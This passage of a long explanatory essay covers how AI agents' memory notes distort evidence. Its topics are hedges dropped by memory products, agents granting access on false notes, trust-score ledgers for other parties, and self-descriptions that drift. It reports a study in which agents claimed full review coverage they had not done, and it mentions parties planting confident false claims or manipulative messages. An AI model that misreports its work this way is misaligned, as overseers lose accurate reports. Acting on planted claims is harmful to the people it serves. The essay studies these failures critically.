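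Mem0's note in one of these cases began "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". As a record of the conversation it isn't bad. It has a date, and the promotion was real. It leaves out who mentioned the promotion, and nothing in it warns that the role may have ended. But no store can record a correction that it never receives, and Kwon reports no result for a word-for-word store in this test. The experiment therefore shows the danger of acting on an old note, without showing that better wording would have prevented the wrong grants. (When such a note should expire is a separate question.)

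In a second test, Kwon gave remarks that Alice was now an administrator to the two products and to a store that kept every message verbatim. Both products turned the remarks into flat statements, often with a date. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but the five wordings in the paper's appendix are casual and express no doubt, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." A flat note based on that message omits who said it but loses hardly any uncertainty. This may be why the verbatim store did little good by itself. Four of the five models granted as many requests with it as with the rewritten notes, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted fewer.

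Other tests show more clearly that memory products remove real doubt. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon told Mem0 that "rumor has it" Alice now had administrator access after a reorganization. Mem0 stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which dropped the rumour and added an unsupported date. *Manufactured Confidence* includes a similar trial of Zep, which stores facts as a graph with dates. Zep turned "probably" into a flat fact in none of 12 attempts, but turned "rumor has it" into one in 11 of 12.

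### Flat wording, hedges and sources

Kwon tested which part of a note the agents respond to by putting the false claim directly into the prompt in seven wordings. The table gives the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim that Alice is an administrator | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
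| "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that believes the claim completely scores 81%, because the remaining requests are either allowed for viewers anyway or forbidden even to administrators. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a claim is worded, not to its source. The table only partly supports this. Naming an ordinary user as the source made almost no difference except with Haiku 4.5. But the flat statement had already reached the maximum score, so the test could not have shown whether an official source carries extra weight.

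Hedges also differ in strength. "Reportedly" worked no better than a flat statement on four of the five models. The average rate of wrong grants for "may", "might" and "probably" was at most 13% on any model, so "may" and "might" must have prevented nearly all wrong grants. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly", compared with 27 to 54% for the main five. In the explanations Kwon read for requests granted on "reportedly", GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases but granted the request anyway.

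When Alice really was an administrator and an unhedged claim put her at viewer level, all three models that Kwon tested refused every legitimate request, so the models were not simply inclined to say yes. In a second task, approving expenses against a budget, a figure stated without hedging again caused the same errors whatever its source, but adding "probably" helped less than it had in the access task.

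In experiments on other tasks, models were inconsistent in how they weighed a source. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was after they had read one new piece of information. When the information was stated plainly, it moved their estimates by 16 to 29 points on average. Adding "Someone said that" before it reduced this shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 model set-ups, though nobody knows how large the reduction should be. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it described the source as 90% reliable. Another model stayed between 7 and 10% throughout. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its reliability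 as 0%. A note should still name its source because a person or a better model may use that information, but the name alone won't make an agent cautious.

### Four remedies

Kwon tried several ways to make the access agent safer. A remedy has to stop the agent from acting on false notes without stopping it from acting on correct ones, so the table shows results for both.

| Remedy | Wrongly granted when the note was false | Left undecided when the note was correct |
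|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% |
| An "unverified" label beside the note | 18 to 77%, depending on the model | 0 to 74% |
| An instruction not to trust the note | 0% | 100% |
| A second source, an accurate staff directory | 0% | 0% |

The label had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen, which is puzzling because "recorded but never verified" had stopped both in the earlier test. Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a label attached to a confident statement, but has to deal with doubt that is part of the statement. The test did not isolate this difference, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

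The instruction not to trust the note required the agent to pass on any request that depended on the note. The agent had no other information about Alice's level, so it passed on everything.

The third remedy is to change the instructions for the model that writes the note. Kwon told it to keep any hedge or attribution and never to state a tentative claim as fact. With notes on hedged rumours, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of requests left undecided, the right outcome for a rumour, rose from 35% to 70%. The agent still acted normally on notes about well-founded statements. Preserving the wording is therefore worth doing, but it can't protect against someone who plants a false claim, because that person can state it confidently.

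The second source worked best. With the directory available, three models made the right decision on every request, even without a warning about the note. But this directory was always right, and a real one may be out of date. A second source also has to contain something that the note's source lacks. Rereading the log would not have helped with Alice's lapsed role, because the log contained her promotion but not its end. For the print shop, the agent could compare its notes with the delivery dates recorded by the company's warehouse.

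### Keeping evidence apart from claims

A store can also separate what someone said from what the model made of it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe a system called MemIR that has three main types of record. *Spans* are passages copied word for word from the conversation. *Cues*, such as names, dates and topics, exist only to help with searching. *Claims* are statements that a model writes on the basis of the spans, and they are the only records that the system treats as facts. Each cue or claim $x$ has to satisfy the rule

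$$\emptyset \neq \mathrm{supp}(x) \subseteq S$$

where $S$ is the set of all spans and $\mathrm{supp}(x)$ is the set of spans that $x$ cites as support. In other words, every cue and every claim must cite at least one original passage.

When a question comes in, the search may match any type of record. MemIR then replaces each matching span or cue with the claims linked to it, or discards the match if it has no linked claims. It ranks the claims together with their evidence, and a model selects a few, marking each as a direct answer or as support. The answering model receives these claims with their passages and dates. It has instructions to reply that the evidence is insufficient if the claims don't settle the question.

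Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation that contains a plan for 3 p.m. and a later change to 4 p.m. A search finds both because both are relevant. MemIR gives the 4 p.m. claim as the direct answer and keeps the 3 p.m. one as history. The print shop's order 5 has the same structure. Entry 412 supports the claim that the shop *expected* to deliver on Friday, and entry 431 that the order *arrived* on Friday.

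On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 points, compared with 40.7 for the best of five rivals. It did particularly well on contradictory statements (32.3 against 20.6). It was also better at declining to answer when the conversation contained no answer (37.5 against 25.0), though that gap is only five questions out of 40. On LoCoMo, it beat every rival on three of the four types of question, but it scored 70.2 on questions that combine several facts, below the best rival's 74.8.

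These tests score only the final answers, so they don't show how many claims in the store were faithful. As with SOMEM, a working source link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim, and the rule about spans doesn't require the model to keep hedges such as "probably".

Writing more claims doesn't solve this. Jin and colleagues got their best LoCoMo results with a limit of about 12 claims per page of conversation. Higher limits lowered the scores, perhaps because the extra claims were redundant. The prompt in *Belief Memory*, by Liao and colleagues, asks for 14 to 20 notes per session if there is enough material. That target may lead a model to pad a thin session with inferences.

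### A template for one note

Labelled fields help these details survive when a model later shortens the note. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims twice, once with the source and degree of certainty on labelled lines and once with the same information in brackets. A model then had to fit each claim and seven unrelated notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt about the claim survived in 30% of cases with labelled lines and 14% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. The gap on Haiku 4.5 was almost the same for 60 new claims. Padding the bracketed version with extra words did not help, and the format made little difference when the word limits were looser.

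A label that survives can still fail to influence the agent, as the "unverified" label did. The claim itself should therefore be no stronger than the evidence supports, with the label as a second safeguard. The template below adds source links and the exact words. Including the exact words worked for Panthi and colleagues. The two example notes could replace "unreliable, often misses deadlines".

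| Field | What goes in it | Delivery record | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement, no stronger than the evidence | Six of seven deliveries arrived on time. Order 5 was two days late, after a warning. | The print shop may deliver slowly in May because it may be losing its driver. |
| Basis | Observed, reported, planned or inferred | Observed | Reported at second hand |
| Source | One line for each person or system | Delivery entries in the log; the shop's email for the warning | A colleague in marketing; original source unknown |
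| Certainty | The source's own degree of doubt | The count is certain, but seven deliveries are few for a forecast | "heard" for the driver, "probably" for the delays |
| Held | The period the claim covers | Orders 1 to 8 | May |
| Written | The date of the note | 12 May | 12 May |
| Exact words | The decisive phrase, copied | "Your leaflets will arrive on Friday, not Wednesday." | "deliveries will probably be slow this month" |
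| Source links | Identifiers of log entries | All entries for orders 1 to 8, including 412, 431 and 502 | 640 |

The source field needs room for several lines because sources can disagree. In Kwon's test, the labelled form did worst on claims with conflicting sources because it had only one line for them. If the print shop blames the courier for a delay and the courier blames the shop, each account gets its own line, and the claim should be that they disagree.

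Neither note contains the word "unreliable". If the model concludes that the shop is a poor choice for urgent jobs, it should write that in a third note, mark its basis as "inferred", and link to the log entries that support the first two. An agent with no urgent job can then ignore the conclusion and read the delivery record.

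## Who writes the score and who writes the text in notes about others

The template for a single note has no field for a score, but the purchasing agent may need one. Ordinary code can sort forty printers by score, or skip every printer below −3, without calling a model, but it can't do that with a paragraph of text. The text gives reasons, which a model or a person can weigh against the job at hand. A party note therefore often carries both a score and text, and either can be wrong. Who writes each determines whether an error in one will show up as a conflict with the other.

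### What the number measures

People rated each other this way before AI agents did. On Bitcoin-OTC, an online marketplace where strangers traded bitcoin, users gave each other a score from −10 to +10 and a short comment. Cobot's *What the WoT is for, how it works* summarizes a 2014 guide to these web of trust (WoT) ratings. It describes a trader with a combined score of 33 and the comment "broken shocks, refunded". A buyer can infer from the score that a deal with this trader will probably go well, and can learn from the comment what can go wrong and what the trader does about it.

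Users disagreed about what the score measured. Most scored how reliable a person was, but one participant, Mircea Popescu, wanted the score to measure "how well I am acquainted with this guy", according to Cobot's *Contravex WoT articles*. Under his definition, a user could give a 10 to a notorious swindler they knew well, or to someone they knew well from tiny trades, and a 1 to someone they hardly knew after trades worth millions.

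A single number also doesn't show what the party is good at. Cobot's *RIPple, the definitive discussion* points out that an agent might be trustworthy for information but unreliable for paid work. The print shop's −3 could refer to its punctuality, its print quality or its prices. A score needs a label for what it measures. Otherwise, the agent may avoid a punctual printer for an urgent job because its colours were once too dark.

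### The Cobot Interaction Ledger

Cobot is a small program for running agents that exchange messages and payments with other agents. In *Peer Interaction Ledger* (March 2026), David proposed that each Cobot agent keep a three-table record of everyone it deals with.

| Table | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | Identifier, channel, first and last contact, number of interactions | Code |
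| Interactions | Every message in either direction, with its time and full text | Code |
| Assessments | Information score, trust score, rationale and date | Code writes the information score, and the model writes the trust score and rationale |

The *information score* runs from 0 to 10 and measures how much the agent has seen of a party. Code computes it from the number of interactions, the period they cover and the number of earlier assessments. Three to five interactions within a week give a score of 2 or 3, and more than fifty over at least six months give a 9 or 10. A score of 0 means the agent knows nothing about the party, not that the party is bad.

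The *trust score* runs from −10 to +10. The model writes the score and its rationale in one tool call, after a milestone such as a finished task or a broken promise. The database rejects an assessment that has no rationale. Whenever the party gets in touch again, code puts both scores, the latest rationale and the history of contact into the model's prompt. Each score affects how to read the other. For example, a trust score of +3 with an information score of 1 is a promising start, while −8 with an information score of 8 is a well-founded warning.

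In one of David's examples, another agent promises to send its half of an analysis within two hours. It has sent nothing after 24 hours and doesn't answer a reminder. The Cobot agent records a score of −3 with these facts as the rationale, and three days later it declines the same agent's next request.

David treats the rationale as the main signal and the score as a summary of it. Cobot's *Assbot WoT website specification* contrasts this with a 2015 design that treated comments as a supplement to the numbers. Putting the rationale first comes from how Bitcoin-OTC users behaved, and David describes it as a design principle that nobody has formally proven.

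The plan for who writes the score changed within days. Doxios, a Cobot maintainer, objected to having the model assign it because different models would judge differently and a party could write messages that manipulate the model. David then had code compute the only score and left the model to write just the rationale. But on that scale a known scammer with 34 interactions would get a 6 or 7 and look like an established partner, so David brought back the model's trust score beside the computed one. Doxios approved the change but noted that the original risk had returned, since one model might give +3 where another gives +6.

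The revisions left parts of the document out of date. David requires the full text of every message because a shortened one would lose its value as evidence. But the risk table still relies on a "200-char preview limit" to keep the database small, and another table estimates about 200 bytes of storage per interaction. Some worked examples also don't match the formula. In one, a party with 20 interactions has an information score of 8, but the formula gives at most 7.

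The assessments have dates, but a score from six months ago counts as much as yesterday's. David left time decay for a later version.

All this is still a proposal, although the code exists. David submitted about 600 lines of it in *add peer interaction ledger plugin*, and Doxios approved them on 9 March 2026, but they had not been merged into the main program by 7 April. On 22 April, PyPI's *recent updates for cobot* (2026) listed a single release, dated 1 March, five days before the proposal. Only about two Cobot agents were in active contact at the time, so there was little behaviour to judge. The proposed trial would test whether an agent with the ledger treats good and bad partners differently, which would show whether the scores influence the agent but not whether they are correct.

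### The argument for a single author

Cobot's owner was reluctant to have the model judge a party in the same call that answers that party. In response, *Cobot Cortex Plugin* (David, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate model call reviews recent dealings in the background, every half hour or after five interactions. This call writes the assessments and short "beliefs", such as "reliable recurring collaborator", and both go into the main model's prompt.

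David reports that judgements made mid-conversation were shallow in simulations. A typical rationale was "Consistent, reliable, completed task", and the model missed patterns across several interactions. Doxios asked for the results behind this claim, and David added a summary but no figures or method.

Doxios also worried that the two texts in the prompt could conflict, for instance if the ledger showed a good history while a belief contained a warning. At one point David planned to show only facts from the ledger and leave all judgement to the beliefs. That would have removed the conflict, but the beliefs expire after two hours, and the agent would then have forgotten why it distrusted anyone. The final version keeps both texts in the prompt, and David calls a contradiction "structurally impossible" because the same author writes both.

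If one component updates a note's score in March and another updates its text in May, the two may describe different periods. A single author who writes both at once bases them on the same evidence and gives them the same date.

But the design allows contradictions. Code limits any change in the trust score to three points per review, so that one bad judgement can't ruin a party's standing, but it leaves the rationale unchanged. In David's example, a party with a score of +3 shows a pattern that suggests fraud, and the model lowers the score to −1. The limit would raise that to 0, so the agent would read a neutral score next to a warning about fraud. Beliefs can also differ from the assessments, because if the ledger fails to save an assessment, the program logs the error and updates the belief anyway.

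Having a single author write both the score and the text keeps them consistent only if nothing later changes one without the other. When code limits a score, it should also store the model's original score and state in the note that the score was limited.

The tool for recording an assessment lists the trust score before the rationale. A model that fills in the fields in that order picks a number and then writes reasons for it, although the number is meant to summarize the reasons. Putting the rationale first has no downside, though it would make less difference for models that reason at length before they call a tool.

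### The argument against a single author

If the same author writes the score and the text, both can contain the same error. The print shop's score of −3 agrees with the text "unreliable, often misses deadlines", so comparing them would not reveal such an error.

Suppose the question is whether a party is safe to use for urgent work, and each author answers wrongly 20% of the time. If one author writes both the score and the text, the two always agree, and both are wrong in 20% of notes. If two independent authors write them, the score and text disagree when exactly one author is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of notes. Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of notes.

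Two models that read the same log fall in between, because some of their errors have a common cause. A false excuse, an unclear entry or a message written to manipulate the model can mislead both, and similar training can lead them to the same misreading. Other errors are separate, such as when one model miscounts the deliveries or overlooks an entry.

The correlation $\rho$ between the authors' errors expresses how much they have in common. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both authors always err together. With an error rate of $p$ for each author:

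$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

| Authors, each wrong 20% of the time | Disagree | Both wrong | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author for both signals | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Two authors, correlation 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Two independent authors | 32% | 4% | 6% |

The 0.5 value is only an illustration. An operator can estimate the real value by having both models judge parties whose records a person has checked and counting how often both are wrong.

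A disagreement is useful only if something resolves it. Rereading the print shop's eight orders costs about six cents, so doing it for 32% of such notes would add about two cents per note. If the rereading always found the right answer, independent authors would cut the error rate from 20% to 4%. If a third model did the rereading and was also wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the rate would be 10.4%, about half the original. The reduction would be smaller if the models had errors in common.

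Cost is not a major obstacle to adding a second author, since David estimates that a background review every half hour would cost at most $0.38 a day. Keeping the two authors' judgements independent is harder. David's background model receives the existing assessments and summaries of recent activity but never the raw conversations, so it would tend to repeat earlier mistakes. A second author should read the log entries and write its own judgement before it sees any other.

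Checking a log against an independent record, like the staff directory in Kwon's tests, is more useful than adding another reader of the same log, because it can reveal a false entry that anyone reading only the log would believe.

### One fact in two stores

Database engineers call a similar problem the *dual write*. Suppose an online shop keeps each price in its main database and in a search index. A program changes a price in the database but crashes before updating the index. Customers now see the old price in the search results and the new one at the checkout, and nothing in the database or the index marks the price as wrong. Two programs that change the price at the same moment can cause the same mismatch without a crash if their changes reach the database and the index in a different order.

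One remedy is to keep both values in the same database and save them in a single *transaction*, which either succeeds completely or changes nothing. Another is to write to only one store and derive the other from it. If neither is possible, a program can compare the stores at intervals and repair the differences.

Cobot's ledger stores the score and the rationale in the same row, so it can't save one without the other. The beliefs are in a separate store, so they may not match the ledger if a write to the ledger fails.

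The ledger also has a small dual write, since it stores every message as a row and keeps a separate count of interactions for each party. In reviewing David's code, Doxios warned that the count would drift if any part of the program raised it without adding a row. The program already seems to add rows without raising the count. By Doxios's description, only incoming messages raise it, but the agent's replies also add rows, so one message and one reply would produce two rows and a count of one. The safest fix is to drop the stored count and have code count the rows when needed.

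The comparison with databases is limited because an online shop sets its own price, so its two copies of the price only need to match each other. A score and a text must also match the log. If the log supports neither a score of −3 nor the text "unreliable", a transaction that saves them together keeps them consistent with each other, but both are still wrong.

### Letting code compute the number

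Code can compute the score from the log while a model writes the judgement. Every party's score is then calculated the same way, and nobody can raise a score by arguing for it.

A trust score measures only what the programmers chose to count. In *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (2026), a draft standard for recording dealings between two parties, the formula multiplies measures of a party's connections, the integrity of its records and the variety of its interactions. Such a score can help expose a network of fake identities, but it would not reveal that a print shop with many partners and flawless records delivers late.

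Cobot's information score has a similar weakness because it measures contact, and most of the contact gives little evidence of punctuality. Eight orders with 30 messages over three months would give the print shop a 6 or 7, even though the agent has seen only seven deliveries.

David says in one place that this score is impossible to fake, but elsewhere describes how someone could inflate it by sending a hundred trivial messages or by waiting six months between two messages. The agent can inflate it too, because earlier assessments count towards it. In one example, an agent assesses the same party eight times in three days. In the submitted code, assessments can add at most one point out of ten, but they should add nothing, because repeating a judgement gives the agent no new evidence.

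For the print shop, the plain count of six on-time deliveries in seven would serve better than a general score. If the agent needs a single figure to compare printers, code can derive it from the counts. If every rate of lateness seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance that the next order arrives on time is

$$\frac{6+1}{7+2} \approx 78\%$$

The agent can then set the threshold for each job. No single trust score could suit both restocking a cupboard, where a 78% chance may be enough, and Saturday's trade fair, where it may be far too low.

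Code can also produce wrong scores. If it treats every order that never arrived as a failure, the cancelled order 7 counts against the shop, and other suppliers' cancelled orders count against them too. But a programmer can find the faulty rule, correct it once and recompute every score, whereas someone has to find a model's misjudgements one note at a time.

### When the score and the text conflict

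The arrangements would have played out differently for the print shop.

| Who writes what | Number | Text | What a comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes both | −3 | "Unreliable, often misses deadlines" | Nothing |
| Two models write one each | −3 | "Six of seven deliveries arrived on time" | A bad score beside a good record |
| Code counts and a model judges | 6 of 7 on time | "Unreliable, often misses deadlines" | "Often" is wrong |

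The third arrangement is the best starting point. It takes little compute, and later readers can check the judgement against the count. The model should receive the count before it writes, which might have prevented the word "often". A second model should be added where a wrong judgement would be expensive, such as for a supplier that handles half the company's orders.

A note's score is hard to compare directly with its text. One way to detect a conflict between them is to show a model only the text, ask what score it would expect, and flag the note if the stored score is far from that. Models use scales differently, so the permitted gap should be set by testing the check on notes that a person has judged consistent.

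When the purchasing agent finds a conflict between the score and the text, it should not average them. A score of −3 and a text that deserves +3 would average to 0, which would make the shop look like one the agent had never used. The agent also should not automatically trust whichever is newer, since that may be the one with the mistake. A better procedure follows.

1. Check whether both signals cover the same subject and period. A low score for print quality doesn't conflict with a text about punctuality, and the remedy is to label them.
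2. Recompute the counts from the log.
3. Have a model write a new judgement from the log entries and the counts, without seeing the old one.
4. Replace the number and the text together, under one date, and record the conflict in the log.

All this costs six cents, so the agent can do it before it places order 9. If it can't reach the log in time, its choice should depend on the job. It can send the print shop a routine order, because a delay would do little harm and the delivery will add to the record. For the trade fair order, it should ask a person or use a printer with a longer record.

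### Whether models' opinions match what parties did

None of the designs so far includes a test of whether a model's scores are accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) had four models judge the trust between a fictional professor and a prospective PhD student over five conversations. After each conversation, the model summarized its own answer, and the summary went into the next prompt, much like a party note that grows over time.

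GPT-4o's analysis looks sensible on the whole. It described trust as growing while the student did good work and as strained after he missed a second deadline. But after the first conversation it claimed that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach, which he had not. Debnath and colleagues do not report whether the invented request appeared in later summaries. The study is a small pilot with models that are now old. The researchers assessed the answers by reading them and had no record of behaviour to check the judgements against.

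Nakayashiki's experiment with unreliable tools comes closer, because each tool's true record was visible. A similar test for notes about other parties would be easy to build. Researchers could write logs for a hundred suppliers with known rates of lateness, have models score the suppliers, and compare the resulting ranking with the true one. They could then add a rude email or a charming excuse to some of the logs, leave the deliveries unchanged, and measure how far the scores move.

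### Judging motives

David's instructions for the assessing model include "Do NOT speculate about intent," but one of his examples breaks this rule. In it, a party makes five small requests that go well, then makes a large one, disputes the result and demands that the agent redo the work. The agent lowers the party's score from +3 to −6 and writes that the pattern "suggests deliberate trust-building before exploit".

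That may be true, but an honest customer could leave exactly the same log. Sensible buyers start with small orders, and people dispute correct results because they have misread them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of parties are swindlers, and that the pattern occurs with 80% of swindlers and 5% of honest parties. The probability that a party with this pattern is a swindler is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 25\%$$

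So three out of four such parties would be honest, even though the pattern is sixteen times as common among swindlers.

The agent is also judging a dispute about its own work. According to the rationale, the results "appear accurate on review", but the agent did the review itself. If it made an error in the data and missed it on review, the customer received a −6 for a valid complaint.

The agent usually doesn't need to know the other party's motive. It can record what happened (five small requests, a large one, a dispute, and who checked the result) and choose a precaution that makes sense whatever the motive was. In the later design, David has the model accept small requests from a party with this history but ask for more verification before large ones, so an honest customer loses little.

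The print shop's warning about order 5 raises the same question. "Our cutter has broken" may be true, or the shop may have put a better-paying customer first. The log doesn't show which. If the shop later wrote "we moved your job back for a bigger client", the note could quote that admission. Without one, the note should record the delay and the shop's explanation, and leave the question open. A guess at a motive is hard to correct, because once the agent has labelled the shop dishonest, even a year of on-time deliveries can look like waiting for a chance to deceive.

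### Fairness to the party

The print shop can't see its score of −3 or the note, so it can't point out that the agent cancelled order 7 or work out why the orders stopped. Cobot's ledger is also private, and no other agent can write to it. This protects the scores from manipulation but leaves the agent to find its own mistakes.

David describes an operator who finds a score of −2 for a party that took six hours to acknowledge a delivery. The operator considers this too harsh and adds a general instruction that replies within twelve hours are acceptable. The instruction helps with future judgements, but the −2 stays in effect until the model next assesses the party. The commands in David's code let an operator list and read assessments but not correct them. An operator who changes the standard should also have the model redo every judgement it made under the old one.

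The agent should judge all parties by the same standard. If the company switches to a stricter model, the print shop's score may fall even though its conduct hasn't changed, so the agent should rescore all printers with the new model before comparing them. It should also compare printers on similar jobs, since a printer that gets only rush jobs will miss more deadlines than one that gets routine orders.

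To be fair to the other party, the agent could ask about a problem before it lowers their score. In one of David's examples, a partner is two hours late with promised work. The model recommends a polite reminder before any negative judgement, because this is their first dealing and it can't yet tell whether the delay is typical. The partner's reply belongs in the log like any other message, and the note can cite it as the partner's own account. The reply shouldn't raise the score by itself, because that would reward good excuses. But if it contains a claim that the agent can check, such as "you cancelled that order", the agent should check it.

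Notes about people need more care than notes about companies or programs. For now, David proposes that Cobot assess everyone, including human users, because an agent that serves strangers benefits from knowing how they behave. He also lists three objections. People may not expect a chatbot to keep judgements of them. An agent that rates its own operator is judging the person meant to supervise it. And a model trained to be helpful may give every user a good score, which would make the scores useless. He suggests letting operators restrict assessments to certain channels, but only in a later version.

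A purchasing agent can more easily separate judgments about a company from judgments about its employees. It needs to know whether a print shop delivers on time, but it rarely needs an opinion of the employee who answers the shop's emails. The delivery record can name only the company, and the employee's name can stay in the message log.

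## Notes an agent keeps about itself and its task

The purchasing agent also writes notes about itself and its task. Some describe lasting traits, such as "I always confirm before sending" or "I write short, polite emails". Others, its *working notes*, record the current task's goal, the progress so far and the instructions that apply. The agent reads the notes about its traits at the start of every session, so a mistake in them can affect months of work. It relies on the working notes most just after a compaction, when it has little other information, and a mistake in those can do damage within minutes.

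### From character summaries to files the agent edits

Early self-descriptions were summaries of memories. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town in which a language model ran each resident. Many of the program's prompts included a short description of a resident. To write one, the program searched the resident's memories for core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, had a model summarize the results of each search, and added the resident's name, age and personality. It rebuilt the description at intervals and reused the stored copy in between. A search for core characteristics is likely to return memories that read like character sketches, so an early description can become evidence for the next one.

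Some current agents keep notes about themselves and their tasks in files they can edit. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists several used by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. SOUL.md defines the agent's persona and tone, AGENTS.md contains rules of behaviour, and MEMORY.md holds long-term memories distilled from daily notes. The agent reads SOUL.md at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. According to an unofficial manual, OpenClaw Launchpad's *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide*, the official template describes the file as "yours to evolve" and includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

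In its documentation, OpenClaw advises users to put tone, opinions and boundaries in SOUL.md and to leave out life stories and changelogs. This is sensible because a persona file contains instructions. An agent that edits its own files can easily turn the instruction "Be brief" into the claim "I am brief", which, unlike the instruction, can be false.

### Why self-models drift

When an agent writes about itself, no one else is there to object to a flattering account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately agents describe work they have just finished. They gave 12 models review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and asked what each review had covered. All the files fitted in the context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one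 line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context, a very generous standard. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents had the records of their own tool calls in context, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, though they did not test this. OpenAI had trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet the three GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. These findings don't depend on an intent to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) likewise defines false completion reports by the mismatch between the report and the record of execution.

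These rates won't hold for all work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus. But the results show how a false self-model can arise from an accurate log. The log contains both the tool calls and the agent's message that it reviewed everything. A model that later writes a self-model from such messages will conclude "I read every file", so it should work from the tool calls instead.

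Self-models also drift because the agent selects the evidence for them. In *MicroVerse*, a simulation by Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 competed for water. Each had a fixed original profile and an editable current one. Each agent decided which events to store and scored their importance from 1 to 10. When the scores of its new memories reached a set total, it saw both profiles and some of its most important memories, and could revise the current profile. One agent, Hale, revised its identity five times in a single run without completing a trade, and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception".

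The schedule for reflection also affected how many profiles changed. When Ng and colleagues set the total at 40, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles within 40 steps. Two did so when it was 80, and one when it was 150. Each setting was run only once, and different numbers of agents survived, so the figures are only suggestive. The wording of the prompt may matter too, because an agent asked to compare its old and current selves may infer that it should have changed. Ng and colleagues saved every profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent had revised it, which is good practice whenever an agent edits its own description.

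Finally, an agent may later act the way its self-description says it does. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that stressed caution, then replaced it with one that stressed quick decisions. A judge model scored how much the quick style showed in its answers to five risky workplace questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

| Self-description | Stored memories | Score for the quick style |
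|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | 2.0 |
| Quick | None | 7.0 |
| Quick | From the quick period | 7.0 |
| Cautious again | From the quick period | 5.4 |

The edit alone moved the score by five points. Restoring the old description brought it back by only 1.6 points, so 68% of the shift remained. Tallam interprets this as a ratchet, in which memories preserve a change after someone has undone it in the visible file. A simpler explanation is that the agent may have answered briskly to suit its users, since the memories came from users who repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam did not test an agent that had the same memories but kept the cautious description throughout, which would have separated the two explanations. Either way, restoring the text of a self-model does not reliably restore the behaviour.

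### Whether models act as they expect to

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated expectations with their actions. The study is relevant to whether an agent's self-description predicts or controls its actions, although it did not involve memory or a log.

Mannekote and colleagues used the trust game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. Three models (Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) played the sender in the role of 50 fictional people who differed in traits such as age, education and personality. Before playing, each model ranked groups, such as age groups, by how much they would trust. The researchers then compared this ranking with the amounts the model sent in each role, using a rank correlation,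 which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The median correlation over nine attributes ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the form of the question. Explaining the game before asking for the ranking did not help. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that models ranked the groups better when predicting dollar amounts instead of levels of trust, but their results support this only for Gemma. Llama 70B did about the same either way, and Llama 8B did worse when predicting dollar amounts. The measure is also coarse, since an attribute with two values, such as whether the person is a US citizen, can score only 1 or −1.

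The next experiment is closer to a self-model. The researchers put a set of beliefs in the prompt while the model played and measured how well its behaviour matched them.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own beliefs) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
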